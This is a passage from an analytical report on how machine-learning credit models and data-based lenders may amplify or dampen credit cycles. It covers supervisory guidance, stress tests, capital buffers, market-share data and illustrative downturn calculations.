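The bank must cut its loans by almost a third or find more capital, although no borrower has defaulted yet. If it were the only bank with a model this pessimistic, its customers could borrow elsewhere. But if many banks bought the same model, they would all be short of capital at the same time. Firms that could not replace their loans might then default, which would push the estimates up again.

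The example exaggerates the likely cut because most banks hold more capital than the minimum and can raise more by keeping profits or selling shares. The Basel rules also require default rates averaged over the credit cycle, but this doesn't remove the effect, because a bank still moves a struggling company to a riskier grade with a higher average. Provisions are more exposed to the cycle because accounting rules require estimates that reflect current conditions and forecasts. Most US banks use fixed capital weights, so a higher default estimate affects them mainly through provisions. US rules require those provisions to cover expected losses over a loan's lifetime from the day the bank makes it.

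Better models could amplify or dampen credit cycles. If a model detects trouble sooner, lenders raise provisions sooner, which tightens credit earlier in a recession. Raising provisions sooner may also spread their cost over several quarters, so less of it falls at the worst moment. There seems to be no published estimate of which effect is larger.

A higher estimate of default risk need not lead a bank to withdraw credit, either. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes a large regional bank whose machine learning models flagged, at least three months ahead, over 95% of the small-business loans that went bad in 2022. The bank used the warnings to contact borrowers and help them, such as by rescheduling their payments. More than 80% of the flagged borrowers did not default. Some would have recovered anyway,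 and the case study gives no comparison group, but it shows that a bank can use the warnings to support borrowers instead of cutting their credit lines.

### What supervisors warn of and propose

In 2025 the Bank of England described a scenario similar to the flawed model example, in which many firms rely on the same open-source component or data library, an unknown error leads them to underprice risk, and the eventual losses force them to tighten credit. The Bank compared this with the mispricing of debt before 2008. It also said that rules for individual firms may not be enough, because a firm has little reason to consider what happens if every other firm makes the same choice.

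The proposed remedies reach different parts of the problem.

| Remedy | What it could improve | Non-bank lenders |
|---|---|---|
| US model-risk guidance | Training data and testing at one bank | Only through partner banks |
| Financial Stability Board practices | The same, and reliance on vendors | Included, but voluntary |
| Stress tests on downturn data | Errors shared by lenders with boom-year data | Usually outside |
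| Countercyclical capital buffer | Banks' ability to lend after losses | Only through banks that fund them |
| UK rules for critical suppliers | Outages at a shared supplier | Indirectly, if they use the same supplier |

#### Guidance on models

The Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. Their *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes out-of-time testing as one way to check a model and advises banks to validate models they buy. It covers conventional machine learning but not generative AI. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. They also withdrew a 1997 guide for examiners on credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance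 for Banks* (2026).

The guidance asks each bank to consider dependence on common data or methods only among its own models. One hundred small banks could each validate the same vendor's model, find it accurate on recent loans, and still share an error that appears only in a recession. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on AI models, which could be an opportunity to address this gap.

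The Financial Stability Board's 12 draft practices, published for consultation in June 2026, apply to all types of financial institution. The board warns that common models and data can amplify herding. It recommends comparing a model with one that uses different data or methods, which is a sensible way to find a shared flaw. But the practices are not binding, and smaller firms may apply only the parts they consider relevant. This flexibility is reasonable for a single small lender, but less reasonable when a hundred small lenders use the same software.

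#### Stress tests

To test for the shared error more directly, a supervisor could have every lender apply its current model to loans from 2007 and report how many defaults it predicts. In Kiefer and Mayock's tests, a model trained on 2015 mortgages missed most of the defaults on 2007 loans. If many lenders had similar gaps between predicted and actual defaults, the supervisor would know that they were all exposed. The main obstacle is that lenders now use inputs, such as detailed bank transactions, that may not exist for loans made in 2007. Ordinary stress tests, which assess whether a bank could survive a severe recession, don't avoid the problem if banks project their losses with models that have the same flaw.

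The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended stress tests specific to AI. Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied for the Bank of England that it was analysing scenarios for AI's effect on the economy and financial markets, and would use them to inform its wider stress tests. The Bank's herding simulations cover AI agents that trade in markets. Its work on lending is at an earlier stage, with a group of public and private experts studying the use of AI in credit risk assessment. Breeden wrote that firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, but that the risks could grow quickly. The International Monetary Fund's October 2024 analysis also focused on capital markets, and the people it consulted named herding and market concentration as the top risk from generative AI there.

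Britain also has a regime for overseeing suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but as of April 2026 the Treasury had not yet designated any. The regime is designed for disruption, such as a cloud provider going offline, so it would do little about a credit model that runs without interruption but makes the same errors for every lender that uses it.

#### Capital buffers

The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that regulators require in good times and can release in bad times. The Bank of England kept the UK buffer at 2% of risk-weighted assets (a bank's loans adjusted for risk) in spring 2026, according to RegAlert's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026).

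In the example above, a bank that also had to meet a 2% buffer would start with capital of about 92 instead of 74. After the same rise in estimated defaults, it could support loans of about 710 if the regulator kept the buffer in place, a 29% cut, or about 890 if the regulator released it, an 11% cut.

Regulators can use the buffer without knowing which model is wrong. But they need to raise it during the boom, when every lender's model may be showing low risk, so they would have to look at measures such as credit growth as well as banks' own estimates. Non-bank lenders don't hold the buffer. A bank with spare capital may keep its credit lines to them open for longer, but the buffer doesn't help a lender whose investors have stopped buying its loans.

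## Forecasting the economy-wide effect of AI in lending

Capital buffers and model guidance apply mainly to banks, so a forecaster needs to know how much credit comes from other lenders and what share of all credit is decided by machine learning models. Nobody seems to publish that share for any country, and the nearest substitutes count quite different things.

| Market | Latest figure | What it counts |
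|---|---|---|
| World, 2019 | $756 billion | New loans by fintech and big tech lenders |
| China, 2023 | 7.5% of GDP | New loans by big tech lenders, estimated |
| US personal loans without collateral, early 2026 | 45% | Fintechs' share of the number of new loans |
| US small firms, 2025 | 29% | Credit applicants that tried an online lender |
| Large euro-area banks, 2025 | about 14% | Banks using AI for credit scoring, inferred |
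| Financial firms worldwide, 2026 | 54% | Firms at least piloting AI for credit risk |

The worldwide total, from De Fiore and colleagues at the BIS, is seven years old. An earlier BIS study estimated $795 billion for the same year, according to Banking Day's *Big tech credit overshadows fintech*.

The figure for China is less certain. De Fiore and colleagues had confidential data from five big tech companies up to 2020. They estimated 2021 to 2023 from the growth in lending at three companies that publish their figures and made about half of the loans in 2020. If lending by the other companies had only kept pace with GDP, the 2023 figure would be about 5.8%. Both estimates count loans made during the year. Around two thirds of Chinese big tech credit has a term of less than a year, compared with 43% of bank credit, so big tech's share of outstanding debt is smaller than its share of new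 loans.

The best data is on US personal loans. According to the credit bureau TransUnion's *Q2 2026 Highlights Unsecured Personal Loans* (2026), fintechs made 45% of the 6.4 million new loans in the first quarter of 2026, up from 34% in late 2024, while banks made 11%. In the third quarter of 2025, fintechs made 42% of new loans but held more than half of the balances, according to TransUnion figures in Auto Remarketing's *TransUnion spots ‘pre-pandemic norms’ in newest auto-finance analysis*. But the whole market is only $281 billion.

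There is less evidence on US small firms. In the Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Report on Employer Firms* (Fed Small Business, 2026), a survey of 6,525 firms, 29% of those seeking a loan, credit line or cash advance applied to an online lender, up from 17% in 2020. Since 38% of firms sought such credit, about 11% of all firms applied to an online lender. Online loans tend to be small and lenders refuse many applicants, so online lenders' share of the money lent is probably well below 29%. The sample is not random.

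More than 85% of large banks in Europe use AI in some form, according to Machado's *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (2026), but far fewer use it for credit scoring. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with ten that do, about 67% of the large banks that reported having such a system in use, according to its *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). This implies about 15 banks, out of the 110 whose reports the ECB used for 2024. At the ten banks in the workshops, people still make the final decision, except on some small retail loans, and no model keeps learning once it is in use.

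The 54% is the highest percentage in the table and also the loosest measure. It comes from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), which covers 352 fintechs and traditional institutions. The figure includes pilots, so a firm trying out a model on a few applications counts as much as one that has automated all its lending.

None of these figures separates lenders funded by deposits from lenders that depend on investors, although a lender's source of funding may matter more for the credit cycle than the software it uses.

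### Why lender-level estimates do not add up

The study of Ant Group's lending compared cities in the same month, so it can't show how lending responds when house prices fall across the whole country. De Fiore and colleagues come closer by using national data from 2013 to 2020. For each 1% rise in house prices, bank credit rose 1.40% in China and 1.02% in the United States. The figures for big tech credit were 0.56% and 0.18%, neither distinguishable from zero. These results agree with the Ant study, but they cover only eight years, during which big tech lending grew from very little, and they don't control for anything else. By the same method, big tech credit in China rose 5.39% for each 1% rise in online sales. That number probably reflects a new industry growing much faster than online shopping, since taken literally it would mean that a 10% fall in online sales cuts big tech credit by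 more than half.

Borrowers who switch lenders cause a different problem. If online lenders cut their lending by 100 and banks pick up 40 of it, total lending falls by 60. A researcher who uses the banks as a comparison group would find a gap of 140 between the two kinds of lender. That estimate correctly measures the difference between them, but it is more than twice the economy-wide effect. In a crisis, banks may be cutting back too. If they pick up none of the borrowers, the same cut of 100 produces a smaller gap and a larger loss of credit.

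The third difficulty is that most of the data come from calm years, when lenders had money and trusted their models. The main exception is the disruption of March 2020, which government aid cut short.

### An illustrative calculation

A bounding calculation can still show what the answer depends on. The one below is an illustration, not a forecast.

If house prices fall by 20%, the Ant study's elasticity for secured bank loans, 0.57, implies that banks cut new lending by 11.4%. If banks supply 80% of new credit to small firms, and the rest comes from lenders that use sales and payment data and don't respond to house prices, total new lending to small firms falls by 80% of that, or 9.1%.

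If the data-based lenders instead withdraw as online lenders did in March 2020, when daily offers on one US platform fell by about 90%, their withdrawal alone reduces new lending by 18%. Including the banks' cut, new lending falls by 27.1%.

Credit outstanding falls more slowly than new lending because firms still owe their old loans. The estimate of outstanding credit here assumes that borrowers repay in equal monthly instalments, over 11 months to the data-based lenders (the average on that platform in 2019) and over four years to the banks. On these assumptions, the data-based lenders make 20% of new loans but hold only about 5% of outstanding debt, because their loans are shorter.

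| | Fall in new lending | Fall in outstanding credit after 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks only | 11.4% | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| Data-based lenders keep lending | 9.1% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| Data-based lenders cut new loans by 90% | 27.1% | 3.6% | 9.6% |

The data-based lenders soften the slump in the second row and deepen it in the third, whether the forecaster measures new lending or outstanding credit. But the softening nearly disappears in outstanding credit, the figure central banks and newspapers usually follow. New lending is the better measure of whether a shop can borrow to buy stock this month, while outstanding credit is better for judging how much the economy is reducing its debt.

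Data-based lenders amplify the fall in new lending if they cut back by more than the banks they replaced, here 11.4%, and dampen it if they cut back by less. Their market share affects the size of the effect but not its direction. If they withdrew, new lending would fall by 19.3% at a market share of 10% and by 35% at a share of 30%.

Several of the assumptions are questionable. The Ant elasticities describe the amounts that existing borrowers owed, but the calculation applies them to new loans. It also combines a housing slump with a lending collapse that happened while house prices were rising. This is plausible, since investors abandoned subprime lenders in 2007, but a housing slump need not cause a withdrawal as complete as the one in March 2020. If banks took on a third of the firms that the data-based lenders turned away, the withdrawal would remove 12% of new lending instead of 18%.

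The benefit in the second row is also uncertain. It is 2.3 percentage points with the Ant figures for secured loans, and 3.4 points for both China and the United States with the national elasticities from De Fiore and colleagues. It falls to 0.6 points if the firms would otherwise have had unsecured bank loans, for which the Ant elasticity was only 0.15.

### Ordinary downturns and rare ones

If the data-based lenders withdraw in one housing slump out of eight, these numbers imply that new lending falls by about 11.4% on average over the eight, the same as with banks alone. Lending falls less than it would have with banks alone in seven of the slumps, and more than twice as much in the eighth. The break-even frequency rises to about one slump in five with the national elasticities, and falls to about one in thirty with the figure for unsecured bank loans.

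Data-based lending can lower ordinary volatility but make rare events more damaging. It also makes the historical record misleading. If the chance that data-based lenders withdraw in a given slump is one in eight, a researcher with data on four slumps would have a 59% chance of seeing no withdrawal, and would then reasonably conclude that the new lenders steady the economy. Investors would see the same record and probably fund the lenders more cheaply, so the lenders' market share could be largest when they withdrew.

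Most forecasts of AI's economic effects are not designed to detect changes in the credit cycle. The economist Daron Acemoglu's widely cited 2024 estimate multiplies the share of work that AI could profitably take over by the average cost saving, which gives a productivity rise of at most 0.66% over ten years. This method can count the savings from processing loans more cheaply. If a lender cuts the cost of assessing an application from $400 to $100, it saves $300,000 on 1,000 applications. The saving is the same whether the lender assesses 100 applications a year for ten years, or 200 a year during a five-year boom and none during a five-year slump. An estimate of average gains therefore leaves out how lending varies between booms and slumps.

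The Financial Stability Board (2024) warned that AI could amplify market correlations and model risk, and so might increase systemic risk, but it did not estimate the size of the increase. In its 2025 report on monitoring AI, the Board set aside possible effects on macroeconomic conditions because their implications for financial stability remained unclear.

A forecaster could combine the two approaches by adding the gain in ordinary years to the loss in a rare bad year, with the loss weighted by its probability. The break-even odds above are a crude version of this. The probability is hard to estimate because there is only one clear case of online lenders to small firms suddenly withdrawing, and correlated errors between lenders could make another more likely.

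### Job losses that the models have not seen

AI could also affect lending by putting many borrowers out of work. Default models learn from past recessions which borrowers tend to lose their income, so they may treat office workers with steady salaries and good credit records as safe even if those workers are the next to lose their jobs. Such a distribution shift could be harder to correct than the ones in most tests on loans from other years, where the models still ranked borrowers fairly well.

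For example, a hypothetical lender has equal numbers of shop workers and accountants applying, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of default is below 8%.

| | Shop workers | Accountants |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate in the training data | 6% | 2% |
| Default rate in an ordinary recession | 12% | 4% |
| Default rate if AI displaces accountants | 6% | 10% |
| Model's prediction after doubling all its estimates | 12% | 4% |

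Overall defaults double from 4% to 8% in both downturns. A lender that responds by doubling every default estimate will be right in the ordinary recession. In the other downturn, it will refuse shop workers who are as reliable as ever and keep lending to accountants, who default at two and a half times the predicted rate. Separate corrections for each occupation would fix this, but smaller groups give noisier signals, as Upstart has found.

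Credit data so far show little sign of an economy-wide effect from AI. In a Fed Small Business survey, 46% of small firms used AI in late 2025, and the vast majority of those saw no change in labour costs because of it. The survey leaves out large employers and would not identify firms that grew without hiring.

Borrowers are under strain, but mainly for reasons other than AI. According to TransUnion's *Consumer Credit Industry Insights* (2026), 4.12% of people with an unsecured personal loan were at least 60 days behind in the third quarter of 2026, the highest third-quarter rate since 2010. Earlier in the year, TransUnion had linked the rise to a larger share of subprime borrowers and to changes in federal student loans, which hit people with weaker credit. If AI were displacing office workers, missed payments would more likely rise among people with strong credit. In late 2025, Upstart's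 index was higher for borrowers with scores in the low to mid 700s than for subprime borrowers, but inflation and high interest rates could also explain that.

AI-driven job loss is therefore a scenario lenders can test now. A lender could raise the assumed default rate for salaried borrowers in the occupations most exposed to AI, leave the rest unchanged, and see how much of its portfolio would lose money.

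### Data that would narrow the range

The most useful missing data would show how non-bank lenders behave when funding is short. In the calculation, better market share figures would change the size of the effect, but only the lenders' behaviour in a slump can change its sign. Supervisors could ask each large online lender for its cash, its unused credit lines and the conditions under which its funders may stop funding it.

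The next data to collect would be monthly approvals and credit limits for the same lenders through a whole recession, since they show credit supply better than balances do. Credit bureaus could add whether a refused applicant got a loan elsewhere within, say, 90 days. Forecasters need this to estimate how much one lender's cut changes total lending.

Forecasts of default also depend on whether they count borrowers or dollars. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the share of personal loan balances at least 60 days overdue fell from 2.01% to 1.95%, while the share of borrowers who were behind rose by 0.6 percentage points. TransUnion attributes the gap to lenders limiting how much they lend to weaker borrowers. A model that predicts how many people will default could therefore be badly wrong while the lender's dollar losses look fine.

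Existing surveys will help less, because a count of firms that use AI doesn't show how much they lend with it. Britain is the most active in running such surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) drew 118 responses from across the financial sector. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the next survey closed on 31 July 2026, with results due by the end of the year. If a later survey asked each lender what share of its new lending, by value, a model approves without human review, it would supply the figure missing from the first table.

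Infrequent data collection also makes forecasting harder. Fewer than half of the authorities that answered the Financial Stability Board's survey collect data on AI every year, and none collects it more often. Offers on the US platform collapsed within about two weeks in March 2020, and an annual survey could have missed the fall entirely. The authorities also lack an agreed definition of AI, so lenders may differ on whether to count a simple scorecard.
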